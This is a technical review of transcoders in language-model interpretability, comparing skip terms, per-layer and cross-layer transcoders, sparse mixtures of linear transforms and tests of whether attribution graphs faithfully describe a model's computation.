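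Lindsey and colleagues give a similar explanation for their own results, in which skip PLTs reconstructed GPT-2's MLPs better than plain PLTs but did not get better replacement scores. They believe skip terms may carry errors from earlier layers and amplify their effect downstream. They add that the two measures can disagree because FVU counts the entire skip term in the transcoder's favor, while the replacement score counts only the part that comes from earlier features. They don't report a test of the proposed cause. A direct test would compare, layer by layer, the errors' share of the skip term's input with their share of the features' input. The 19% threshold shows how small a difference between the two shares would cancel the gain.

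### Counting the skip term in a graph

Lindsey and colleagues seem to fold the skip term into the edges, judging by their description of the replacement score. The graph then has the same types of node as before, and each edge includes all the paths through the skip matrices. A feature's incoming edges still add up exactly to its input, but an edge doesn't show how much of it went through W_skip.

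A graph could instead give the skip term its own node at each layer and token, next to the error node. This would make the skip term's influence visible, but one set of incoming edges couldn't explain the node for every later node it affects, as it can for a feature. A feature has a single activation, whereas the skip term outputs a vector, and different later nodes depend on different parts of it.

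Suppose half of the skip term's input comes from a feature and half from an earlier error, and W_skip sends the two halves in different directions. If one later feature reads only the first direction and another only the second, their true error shares are 0% and 100%. A graph with a single skip node would assign both features 50%, because half of that node's input is error. Error nodes avoid this problem only because they have no incoming edges.

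The strictest choice is to treat W_skip x as unexplained, by holding it constant and adding it to the error node. In the invented example, this would raise the error-node share from 0.28 to 0.84. This is harsh, since graphs routinely include unlabeled influence along the residual stream and through frozen attention heads. But unlike the folded version, it shows how much of the output can be traced back to the prompt through features and the routes that a plain PLT already has.

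It isn't entirely clear which choice the widely used *circuit-tracer* library makes. The paper by Hanna and colleagues doesn't mention a skip term. It describes finding a node's incoming edges with one backward pass that stops at the nonlinearities and at earlier MLP outputs. The package's description, also by Hanna and colleagues, lists transcoder features, error nodes and input tokens as the sources of effects, with no separate skip node. Folding is most likely, because Hanna and Piotrowski, who led the paper, also worked on the study by Lindsey and colleagues. For folding to work, the backward pass has to stop at the features' part of each MLP output and continue through W_skip x. If it stopped at the whole output, the skip term's contribution would have no source in the graph.

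This matters for anyone using the library's per-layer transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained their Gemma 3 transcoders both with and without skip terms, so the same prompt can produce two graphs that look alike but whose edges mean different things. A user can check whether the edges include the skip term by adding up a feature's incoming edges, including those from error nodes, and comparing the sum with the feature's actual input, after allowing for bias terms. The two will differ if the skip term is missing.

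Reporting two replacement scores would be more informative, one with the skip term included in the edges and one with it counted as unexplained. The difference is the share of influence that can be traced to the prompt only through W_skip. In the example, the scores are 0.72 and 0.16, so 0.56 of the total influence depends on the skip term, which is more than three quarters of the explained influence. Computing the second score takes one more attribution run on the same prompt and no new training.

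### Tracing a path and understanding it

There is a reasonable argument that a skip term is unlikely to impede circuit discovery. The important nonlinear steps still happen in features, and a researcher can follow influence through W_skip as far back as the prompt. Attribution needs linearity, and W_skip is linear, so it adds no approximation to the edges. It also adds no nodes. The graph already depends on other unlabeled linear maps, such as the matrices that attention heads use to move information between tokens.

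The assumption that linear steps are unimportant is weak because a matrix can store associations. If the directions for a set of cities are nearly perpendicular, a matrix can map each city to its state with little interference by summing terms that each read one city and write its state. Suppose the skip matrix in one layer maps Dallas to Texas in this way, and the skip matrix in a later layer maps Texas to Austin. One linear path from a "Dallas" feature to a "say Austin" feature then runs through both matrices, and it would appear in the graph as a single edge from Dallas to Austin.

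A reader of that graph would wrongly conclude that the model answered directly, without using Texas as an intermediate step. The reader also couldn't test for that step by suppressing Texas features, because there wouldn't be any. Researchers can distinguish the two-step route from the direct one in the Gemma-2 2B graph because it contains Texas features. Whether trained skip matrices store facts like this is unknown. Storing frequent associations would lower the training error most, so rare facts seem less likely to end up there than common grammatical or formatting patterns.

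The scores don't help detect this. Zhuo and colleagues interpret the influence that passes through features as how much of the computation the graph explains "in terms of features". That interpretation no longer holds with a folded skip term, because a path can run from a token's embedding to the output through the W_skip of several MLPs without touching a feature, and the replacement score still counts it in full.

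So W_skip itself needs interpreting, but researchers do not seem to have published any measurement of how much influence passes through it in real graphs, or any systematic attempt to work out what a trained W_skip does. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* leaves a deeper analysis of the skip connection to future work.

The obvious tool is singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple components:

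W_skip = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each component reads one direction v, writes another direction u, and has a strength σ. If a handful of components had most of the strength, a researcher could label each by collecting the texts on which v · x is largest, as with a feature. But the decomposition forces the directions v to be perpendicular, and a model in superposition has more concepts than perpendicular directions. The components would also be active on nearly every token, with positive or negative values. They could easily be as polysemantic as neurons.

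It may be easier to interpret the matrix through the features that use it. Multiplying a feature's decoder vector by W_skip gives its effective decoder in the next layer. If this points the same way as the original vector, the skip term only strengthens or weakens the feature, and its label still applies. Otherwise, the feature has a second effect that its label may not cover, and a researcher can check which output tokens or later features the new direction favours. For a 12-layer GPT-2 transcoder with 32,768 features per layer, this takes about 360,000 matrix–vector products for the next layer alone, which is a trivial amount of computation. The results would show whether W_skip mostly passes information along, as McDougall and colleagues suppose, or performs computation that should have its own nodes in the graph.

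Another option is to keep linear maps but make them sparse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes replacing an MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms. Few transforms are on for any given input, and each one that is on multiplies the input by its own low-rank matrix. A transform therefore has activating texts and can be labeled, whereas a skip term is a single map that is always active. The mixture is more complex than a single matrix, and Lindsey and colleagues list its advantages and disadvantages compared with transcoders among their open questions.

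They also raise a puzzle about the skip term. One hypothesis is that cross-layer decoders help because MLPs are partly linear and the decoders capture how features propagate through the linear part. A skip term should capture the same propagation with far fewer parameters, so if the hypothesis is right, it's hard to see why skip PLTs do worse than CLTs in attribution graphs. One possible explanation is that errors are passed on, and another is that the skip matrix can't treat similar features differently.

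## Measured effects of skip terms, and cross-layer decoders as the alternative

Three studies have compared skip transcoders with plain ones, and all three found that the skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error at the same L0. Only one computed replacement scores. On GPT-2, the skip term lowered the error but did not raise the score. On Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the score, but less than cross-layer decoders did.

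### Reconstruction error and feature labels

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) proposed the skip transcoder and tested it on the MLPs of Pythia 160M. They compared it with a plain transcoder and with a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the MLP's output from that same output. All three used TopK, with k = 32, 64 or 128 active features per layer, and were trained on 8 billion tokens.

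To measure the damage from reconstruction errors, they replaced the MLP's output with each network's and recorded the increase in the language model's cross-entropy loss (its error in predicting the next token). To measure interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each feature from 40 snippets of text, ranging from strong to weak activations. The same model then used the explanation in two tests. In detection, it judges whether a snippet activates the feature, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate it. Guessing would score about 50 on either test. The table gives the results for transcoders with 32,768 features.

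| Design | k | Increase in loss | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 32 | 1.10% | 74.6 | 70.2 |
| Plain transcoder | 32 | 1.23% | 85.4 | 78.7 |
| Skip transcoder | 32 | 0.73% | 86.4 | 80.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 64 | 0.79% | 71.8 | 67.2 |
| Plain transcoder | 64 | 1.46% | 83.7 | 77.5 |
| Skip transcoder | 64 | 0.59% | 86.9 | 81.1 |

At k = 32 the skip term removes about 40% of the added loss. The k = 32 rows are a safer comparison than the k = 64 rows, where the gap is larger but the plain transcoder does worse than it did with half as many active features. That drop suggests a poor training run.

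The gain in interpretability is small. Paulo and colleagues scored about 500 features per design. If scores have a standard deviation of ten points across features, the difference between two designs' averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A one-point lead in fuzzing is then weak evidence that skip features are easier to label, but decent evidence that they aren't much harder.

An appendix gives the variance explained for six of Pythia's twelve layers. Converted to FVU, the average falls from 16.4% with the plain transcoder to 10.3% with the skip transcoder. Layer 4 improves most, from 25.7% to 12.6%, while layer 10 improves only from 15.6% to 11.2%. Under the power law that Zhuo and colleagues fitted for k on Qwen3, achieving the same relative reduction without the skip matrix would take about 35 times as many active features. This estimate is rough because the law was fitted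 to CLTs on a much larger model, and a 35-fold increase is far outside the range of the fit.

On larger models, the experiments do not isolate the effect of the skip term. For Pythia 410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, Paulo and colleagues trained skip transcoders and autoencoders but no plain transcoders. On Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder adds 0.53% to the loss and the autoencoder adds 1.60%. Some of that gap may come from the skip term and some from using a transcoder instead of an autoencoder.

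They ran no experiments on circuits, but they predicted that skip transcoders would reconstruct circuits better because their reconstruction error is lower. Paulo and Shabalin both later worked on the Neuronpedia study, which tested this prediction.

### Replacement scores on GPT-2 and Llama

Lindsey and colleagues trained PLTs on GPT-2 with and without skip terms, at a range of sparsities, and built unpruned graphs for their 260 prompts. The skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error at every comparable L0, as expected, but their replacement scores were generally a little worse than those of the plain PLTs, except at very high sparsity.

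Within each design, the replacement score rises as reconstruction error falls, but the skip designs follow a curve of their own that lies below the curve for plain ones. A skip PLT therefore gets a lower score than a plain PLT with the same error. If both curves are roughly straight lines with the same slope, a skip term improves the graph when

β × (FVU_plain − FVU_skip) > δ

where β is how much the score rises as FVU falls and δ is the gap between the lines. With β = 1 and δ = 0.05, say, the skip term would have to lower FVU by more than five points before the graph improved at all.

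The same lower curve appears on Llama 3.2 1B, but there the drop in error is large enough to give the skip transcoders a higher replacement score, though still lower than that of CLTs. Lindsey and colleagues don't say why the balance differs between the two models. Two models aren't enough to tell whether size, depth or something about the training of the transcoders is responsible.

The gap δ would be expected if skip terms pass on earlier errors, since FVU counts the whole skip term as explained and the replacement score counts only the part that comes from earlier features and the prompt. The exception at very high sparsity fits this account, because a transcoder with very few active features leaves a large error for the skip term to reduce. In the invented example from the previous section, a skip term of 3.0 units removed 0.3 units of new error, and it helped as long as errors made up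 less than 19% of its input. If it removed 1.0 unit, that limit would rise to 40%. However, the skip term helps most at sparsity levels where the same study advises against training. A researcher who trains at 5 to 10 times the final L0 and prunes the rest is probably using transcoders dense enough for the plain design to do as well or better.

Before fine-tuning, the skip PLT in Lindsey and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment had an FVU of 22.6% and a replacement score of 0.723. Draye and colleagues report higher replacement scores, about 0.8, for CLTs with similar FVUs. Because the prompts differ, this is only weak evidence of an advantage for CLTs, but it agrees with the curves.

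### Smaller graphs on Gemma 3

Google DeepMind's results for the Gemma 3 models are more favourable to skip terms. McDougall and colleagues found that adding one lowered FVU at a given L0 for both PLTs and CLTs. They also built graphs for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" on the instruction-tuned 1B model, and counted how many feature nodes it took to reach a given share of the total influence. CLTs needed fewer nodes than PLTs, and both needed fewer with a skip term.

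The Gemma result counts nodes and doesn't measure error. When skip terms replace a chain of similar features, most of the chain's nodes disappear, but the share of influence that starts at error nodes could stay the same or go up. So the result doesn't contradict the one on GPT-2, because the graphs may well be smaller but no more complete. The Gemma result also comes from one prompt, an acronym whose answer can be assembled from a few words.

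The Gemma 3 release has CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models. For the 4B, 12B and 27B models, McDougall and colleagues provide single-layer transcoders with or without the skip term, so anyone who studies these models has to choose whether to include it. The sets that cover every layer come in two widths, about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and two nominal L0 values, 10 and 100 per layer. On the 4B model, which has 34 layers, an L0 of 10 gives about 6,800 feature nodes for a twenty-token prompt, and an L0 of 100 gives 68,000. By the 5 to 10 times rule, the sparser set suits a pruned graph with about 34 to 68 features per token, which is already a lot to read. The denser set would need either very heavy pruning or a much larger final graph.

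The sparser set is also more likely to benefit from a skip term if the GPT-2 pattern carries over, but that is a guess from a different model family. It would be better to build both graphs for the same prompt and compare their replacement scores twice, first counting the skip paths as explained and then as unexplained.

### What cross-layer decoders buy

The decoder vectors of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also address the problem of information that persists over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues show a single pair of graphs for the "telephone" prompt, one from a per-layer transcoder (PLT) and one from a CLT, each with 10 million features. The PLT and CLT graphs have nearly equal completeness scores (0.78 and 0.80) but very different replacement scores (0.37 and 0.61). Errors supply about a fifth of the input to a typical important node in both graphs, so the replacement scores differ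 mainly because walks through the CLT graph are shorter. Path lengths on the Copenhagen analogy, 3.7 for the PLT and 2.3 for the CLT, are consistent with this. Dividing one minus the replacement score by one minus the completeness score gives about 2.9 steps per backward walk for the PLT (0.63/0.22) and 2.0 for the CLT (0.39/0.20). If the PLT kept its error of 0.22 per step but its walks were as short as the CLT's, its replacement score would rise from 0.37 to about 0.57, most of the way to the CLT's 0.61. These step counts assume that the completeness scores include the output node.

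Comparing CLTs and PLTs with the same number of features favours the CLT, which has more parameters. In a model with 17 MLPs, each CLT feature has one encoder vector and an average of nine decoder vectors, while each PLT feature has one of each, so the CLT is five times as large. With the same training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better than PLTs on some measures and comparable on others. CLTs need fewer features because one CLT feature can replace several PLT features.

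Lindsey and colleagues matched the number of parameters on GPT-2 by giving the PLTs 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs 32,768. The CLTs still had better replacement scores at the sparsities of interest, up to a few hundred active features per token, but the difference was not dramatic.

PLTs are also more practical to train because a researcher can train them one layer at a time. Training a CLT requires holding the decoders for all layers in memory at once, and the number of decoders grows with the square of the model's depth. Someone with one or two GPUs may choose PLTs for this reason, regardless of replacement scores.

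The growth of the residual stream helps explain why cross-layer decoders are useful. In many models, including GPT-2 and the 18-layer model, the stream's length grows roughly exponentially with depth. Each layer divides its input by a measure of that length, so an early layer's contribution has less and less weight in later layers. If the stream grew by 10% per layer, a contribution of fixed size would have only 39% of its original weight after ten layers. Later MLPs have to amplify the contribution to keep it detectable. A PLT needs another feature at each layer to do this, while a single CLT feature can provide all of the amplification.

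A skip matrix could supply the same boosts with far fewer parameters, but it would boost the errors of earlier transcoders too.

### Cheaper ways to write across layers

Several designs try to keep the advantage of cross-layer decoders without the full cost. Lindsey and colleagues tested one that they call the incremental CLT. Its features still read at one layer and write to all later ones, but the decoder belongs to the layer it writes to:

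ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^ℓ (a^1 + a^2 + … + a^ℓ)

Feature 500 in layer 3 and feature 500 in layer 7 therefore write the same vector to the MLP output of layer 9, each scaled by its own activation. For GPT-2, this requires 12 decoder matrices instead of the 78 in a full CLT. The sum inside the brackets can be updated from one layer to the next, so the method takes no more computation than a set of PLTs with the same number of features.

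The table gives the sizes in the GPT-2 comparison. The parameter counts are calculated from the widths and exclude biases. The last column summarises the findings.

| Design | Features per layer | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLT | 131,072 | 2.4 billion | baseline |
| PLT with skip term | 131,072 | 2.4 billion | lower error, but no better replacement score except at very high sparsity |
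| CLT | 32,768 | 2.3 billion | better than PLT |
| Incremental CLT | 98,304 | 1.8 billion | similar to PLT |
| Incremental CLT with skip term | 98,304 | 1.8 billion | comparable to CLT |

The last row is unexpected because a skip term did not improve the PLTs' replacement scores on GPT-2, yet it brought the incremental CLT up to the level of a full CLT. If passing on errors always cancelled the benefit, it should have done so here too. The features of an incremental CLT may already carry much of the information forward, which would keep the skip term small, and a skip term is safe when it is small and removes a lot of error. Measuring the size of W_skip x in both designs would test this. Lindsey and colleagues say only that they are still investigating the result, and it would need to be repeated on another model before anyone built on it.

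They also tried tying the weights the other way round, so that each feature has a single decoder vector for all the layers it writes to, plus a learned scale and offset for each layer. This version needed more adjustment to work and did no better than the incremental CLT.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a third option, in which all features in a layer share one learned linear map to each later layer. They guess that these maps might capture most of the benefit of a CLT, but report no test. For GPT-2, this would take 66 matrices of 768 by 768, or about 39 million parameters, compared with the 1.66 billion extra decoder parameters of a CLT with 32,768 features per layer.

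Such a design would also help explain why skip PLTs fall short. The two candidate explanations are that skip terms pass on errors and that a shared matrix can't treat similar features differently. If the shared maps acted only on what the features write, and not on the whole residual stream, they wouldn't pass on errors but still couldn't treat similar features differently. A replacement score close to a CLT's would then point to the errors as the cause, while a score close to a skip PLT's would point to the shared matrix.

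It may also be possible to drop some of the decoders. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether each feature could write to only a limited range of layers. If every feature wrote only to its own layer and the next three, GPT-2 would need 42 decoder matrices instead of 78, and the 36-layer Qwen3-8B would need 138 instead of 666. How much this would hurt depends on how far past their own layer features write. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, some features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the end of the model, and most fall somewhere in between.

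In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measured how much each source layer contributes to the reconstruction at each later layer. For tokens that represent patches of the image, most of the contribution comes from features in the same layer as the MLP, so the long-range decoders do little. For the token that collects information about the whole image, the contributions are spread over many layers. Keeping only the four most important of the twelve source layers for the final representation recovered the model's original classification accuracy. It isn't clear which kind of token the words of a prompt resemble more, and the final token of a prompt, from which the model predicts, might well behave differently from the rest. Still, the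 result suggests that a uniform limit on range could be a poor way to reduce the number of decoders.

### Linear maps that switch on when needed

Many small linear maps, of which only a few are active at a time, could take the place of a single skip matrix. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, describe such a replacement for an MLP, in a preliminary update from Anthropic:

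ŷ = Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) × U_t V_t x, summed over transforms t

Here φ is an activation function such as ReLU. The first factor works like a feature's encoder and determines whether transform t is on, and how strongly. The second factor is a low-rank matrix, U_t V_t, that acts on the input. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, but the direction a transform writes in depends on the residual stream. A sparsity penalty keeps most transforms off for any given token.

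The motivating case is arithmetic. Transcoders represent addition with a large set of features that each cover one combination of digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Other researchers have found that models arrange numbers in a geometric pattern in which a simple transformation would compute the sum. One linear map could express that transformation, while a transcoder would have to break it into a table of digit combinations. If much of what MLPs do is like this, transcoders may need an impractical number of features to cover it, and whatever they miss ends up in error nodes.

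Each mixture contains transforms of several ranks, with two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32 for every one of rank 512. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, these mixtures had much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and the same L0. Even the smallest mixtures did better than transcoders that used 1,024 times as much computation (32 times the parameters and 32 times the training steps). The researchers add that the transcoders' results seemed to level off at large sizes, possibly because of poor tuning.

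Equal L0 does not mean equal complexity, though. A transform of rank r has about as many parameters as r transcoder features, and the average rank in this recipe is about 83, so twenty active transforms have as many parameters as roughly 1,650 active features. Some of the advantage at a given L0 must come from these extra parameters. So far, the conditions that activate a transform are about as easy to label as a feature's, but its effect on its input is harder to describe. One transform activates on full stops, for instance, and another on Spanish text. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues listed the pairs of features that each transform connects most strongly and found the lists difficult to interpret.

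A second measurement, on the 18-layer model, tested the rank limit that motivated skip terms by comparing how the replacement and the real MLP respond to tiny changes in the input. The mixtures matched the MLP's response considerably better than transcoders did at the same L0, and the transcoders got worse as they grew. The rank limit constrains a mixture much less because each transform can respond in many directions. A skip transcoder also avoids this limit, so it would be a more demanding baseline than a plain transcoder.

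Attribution graphs for these mixtures need a different construction, because a transform doesn't write a fixed vector and so can't serve as a node in the usual way. The nodes come from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream between layers, and each edge is labeled with the transforms it passes through. The advantage over a folded skip term is that when a linear map contributes, the reader can see which map it is and what kind of text activates it.

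It also makes the graphs harder to read. Some of the labels help, but many edges go through transforms that respond to common words such as "is" or "Assistant", which reveals little about the computation. Others repeat what the nodes already show, as when a "France" feature excites a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform. Some influence also remains unexplained because the autoencoders have reconstruction errors. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues think that part of it could be split into pairs of a known feature and a known transform from the layer before, which would turn some of the error into labeled paths, but they have not explored this yet. Their findings on graphs are qualitative and include no replacement scores. Whether lower reconstruction error carries over to graphs has therefore been measured for skip transcoders but not for these mixtures.

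## Whether a small graph with little error describes the model's real computation

A replacement score of 0.8 means that a reader can trace 80% of the influence on an output back to the prompt without passing through an error node. Most of that influence passes through transcoder features, which are trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. The model may compute those outputs by different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different procedures.

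Researchers call a graph mechanistically faithful if its steps are the steps the model takes. Restoring the error vectors makes the local replacement model agree exactly with the original on the prompt, but this doesn't show that the graph is faithful. Ameisen and colleagues compare the agreement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Finding out how far the two models share a mechanism requires comparing them when activations differ from their values on the prompt.

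### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test changes something inside the original model and compares the effects with those the graph's edges predict. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of suppressing a Texas feature and activating one for California, after which the model answers "Sacramento". The paper argues that a graph explains the substitute model first, and the original only if the substitute is faithful. The test still has some independence from the transcoder because the answer comes from the original model. If the substitute misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original.

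But part of the test succeeds automatically. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values over a range of layers, to avoid counting a cross-layer feature's effect twice. Within that range, the effect of feature A on feature B is the same fixed product of decoder and encoder vectors that defines the edge, so suppressing A has to weaken B roughly as predicted. If A excites B in the graph, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a token, then suppressing A tests the graph only through its effects on C and the token.

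On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigns to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, and few pairs had a large predicted influence but no effect, or the reverse. The comparison uses absolute values, so it doesn't check whether the graph gets the signs right. Some pairs probably fall in the range where agreement is close to automatic.

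Tests on single prompts are more concrete but less precise. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" should likewise give 92, but the model answered 91. They usually perturb whole groups of features, try several ranges of layers and keep the range with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often changes the output too little, so they use negative multiples of the original values. A graph that passes such a test has the main paths right, but its individual edge weights remain largely untested.

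Ameisen and colleagues also compared the original model as a whole with the local replacement model. They changed an upstream feature at one token position in both, then subtracted each model's unperturbed run to get a vector of the resulting change at every later layer. One layer after the intervention, the two models' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

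The two figures fit together. If the change in the replacement model is ρ times as long as the change in the original, the squared error relative to the original's squared length is

1 + ρ² − 2ρ × cosine

With a cosine of 0.8, the error is at least 0.36 for any ρ. An error of 0.4 therefore comes almost entirely from direction, which is off by about 37 degrees. This calculation is rough because the cosine and the error are both averages.

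Errors in the predicted change compound over layers. Its direction becomes less accurate gradually, but its size can be far off, and more so in larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, the normalisation divisor grows with the residual stream, which damps a large change, but the local replacement model keeps the divisor from the unperturbed run. PLTs had about the same cosine similarity as CLTs. Their squared error was lower than the CLTs' one layer after the intervention, but it then accumulated slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

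Even the direction got slightly worse as the CLTs grew. In the same 18-layer model, larger CLTs had lower FVU at a roughly constant L0. Anyone choosing a CLT by those two metrics would therefore have picked the largest, which did no better on this test than the smaller ones.

### How sparsity can reward a false account

In the PLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the seven-step path of Copenhagen features looks like repetition, but Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another through the layers. The CLT graph collapses the path into layer 1 and omits this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT graph is unfaithful if the original model works this way. Training favours the shorter path whether or not it is faithful, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for seven.

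Olah reproduced the problem in a single layer. The layer takes the absolute value of each input number, which two ReLU units per number can do exactly:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns just these features. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), 5% of the training data. The layer has no special treatment for p and handles it with three active units. The transcoder learned a single feature that recognises p and writes it out,

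p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

and rotated its three ordinary features so that they stay off for this input. L0 on p drops from three to one. An attribution graph for p would consist of one feature with almost no error, and a reader would conclude that the layer had memorised p.

This memorisation happens only when the transcoder's training data repeats the input and the loss rewards sparsity. In Olah's runs, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two. Ordinary text contains many repeated passages, so a lower L0 target may well produce more features that memorise inputs in a language model's transcoders, though we can't tell from the toy model how many.

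The memorisation feature and the real layer respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first number in p rises from 1 to 1.1, only the first output of the real layer rises. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the memorisation feature raises all three outputs by 0.1. The layer's Jacobian is the matrix of all such responses, and Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real one. The memorisation feature went away, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated. Olah doesn't want a perfect match in real models, because a neuron in superposition serves several features, and its response to an irrelevant one is noise that a good transcoder should leave out. He also asks readers to treat the note as preliminary.

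A per-layer transcoder can misrepresent the model's computation only one layer at a time, because it has to predict its own MLP's real output from the real input with a single nonlinearity. Cross-layer decoders loosen this limit, since a feature in layer 1 can supply part of layer 10's predicted output without any computation in the layers between.

### The argument that CLTs skip steps

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) argue that the CLT loss pushes training towards such shortcuts. Their LessWrong post, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, came from a one-week research sprint. ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists a paper with the same title.

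They start from a network that they built by hand, so its mechanism is known. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is on only if both XORs are true. A PLT trained on this network reads e, f, g and h in the second layer, as the network does. The CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly with about two active features per input, all of them in the first layer. Of its eight live features, four respond to the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and the other four detect that one of the XORs is false. Together they form a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer.

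An attribution graph made with this CLT would have no reconstruction error, so its replacement score would be 1. Yet the real network depends on the second-layer neuron, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation.

The reason is that an active feature can write to more layers with little or no added penalty. TopK limits only the number of active features, so a feature that is already active can write to ten more layers without counting further toward the limit. The tanh penalty of Ameisen and colleagues depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so four vectors of length 1 count as one vector of length 2. The tanh makes the increase smaller still. With c = 4 and an activation of 1, the penalty is 0.9993λ for one decoder vector of length 1 and almost exactly λ for four, while activating a separate feature in each of the four layers would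 add up to about 4λ.

Shortcuts should require many units, because a shallow network usually needs far more units than a deep one to compute the same thing. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a lookup table may become infeasible with more than 16 possible inputs. How often a shortcut is worth the extra units in a language model therefore has to be measured, and their evidence on this is indirect.

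A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) were trained on GPT-2 with 10,000 features per layer and an average L0 of 12 to 15 per layer. The CLT's L0 in layer 0 was often more than three times that in later layers, while the PLTs' L0 was similar throughout. Graphs were also built for Gemma-2 2B with a public CLT and the Gemma Scope PLTs, and the positive contributions to the top output were added up by layer. The total grew steadily with depth for the PLTs, but nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 for the CLT.

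One would expect these patterns if CLTs skip steps, but also if they correctly merge long chains of amplification into one early feature. The Qwen3 CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained fits the argument less well because, although it also has few active features in its last layers, the number of active features peaks in layer 16, nearly halfway through the model.

Lange and colleagues' most concrete case is a passage from the MIT software licence, which Gemma-2 2B continues with "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the PLT graph, one group of late features promotes words related to selling. Another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. This second group fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against it made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". In a licence they made up, the same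 steering shifted the predictions from present-tense verbs to participles such as "printing" and "licensing". They found no counterpart to this group in the CLT graph, where the output traced back mostly to features in layers 0 and 1 that respond to single tokens or fire almost everywhere. The PLT graph would suggest that the model relies mostly on general grammar and a little on memorisation, while the CLT graph suggests that it relies only on memorisation.

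The steering result is decent evidence that the verb features matter to the original model. It is weaker evidence about CLTs in general, because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders in different ways, and this CLT may lack a feature that another CLT would have. A commenter on the post made a similar point. Lange and colleagues replied that the loss encourages CLTs to leave out middle-layer features, and that they were working on more cases. They also acknowledge that in this example the CLT could be right and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the PLTs.

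Another commenter asked for inputs on which the CLT and the toy network give different answers, since unfaithfulness matters mainly when it causes wrong predictions on unusual inputs. Such inputs should be easy to find. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the real network gives e = 2 and i = 1, although the second XOR is false, and a lookup table learned from inputs of ±1 need not reproduce this behavior. Lange welcomed the idea but said faithfulness requires more than matching outputs, because two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods.

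Lange and colleagues' preferred fix is to sum the norms of a feature's decoder vectors across layers instead of taking the norm of the concatenated vectors. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how L0 was distributed across layers. This is expected if the sum stays inside the tanh, because the penalty for a strongly active feature is already close to its maximum. A better test would apply the tanh to each layer's term separately and then add the results, which would penalize a feature by up to λ for each layer it writes to. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting features write only to the next few layers, which would save memory as well.

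### Matching the model's output

If a replacement score can't establish faithfulness, another possible test is whether the transcoders reproduce the model's predictions without error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 skip PLT to do this, which lowered the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 but also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. FVU rose only from 22.6% to 23%, so it barely reflected the drop in replacement score.

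The loss combined the KL divergence with the usual reconstruction error, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction error may have needed more weight. Alternatively, later transcoders may have learned to compensate for the mistakes of earlier ones. That would help when the errors are left in, but the attribution graph corrects them at every layer, leaving nothing to compensate for. The drop is small and comes from a single experiment, but it shows that matching the output better doesn't necessarily make a graph more complete.

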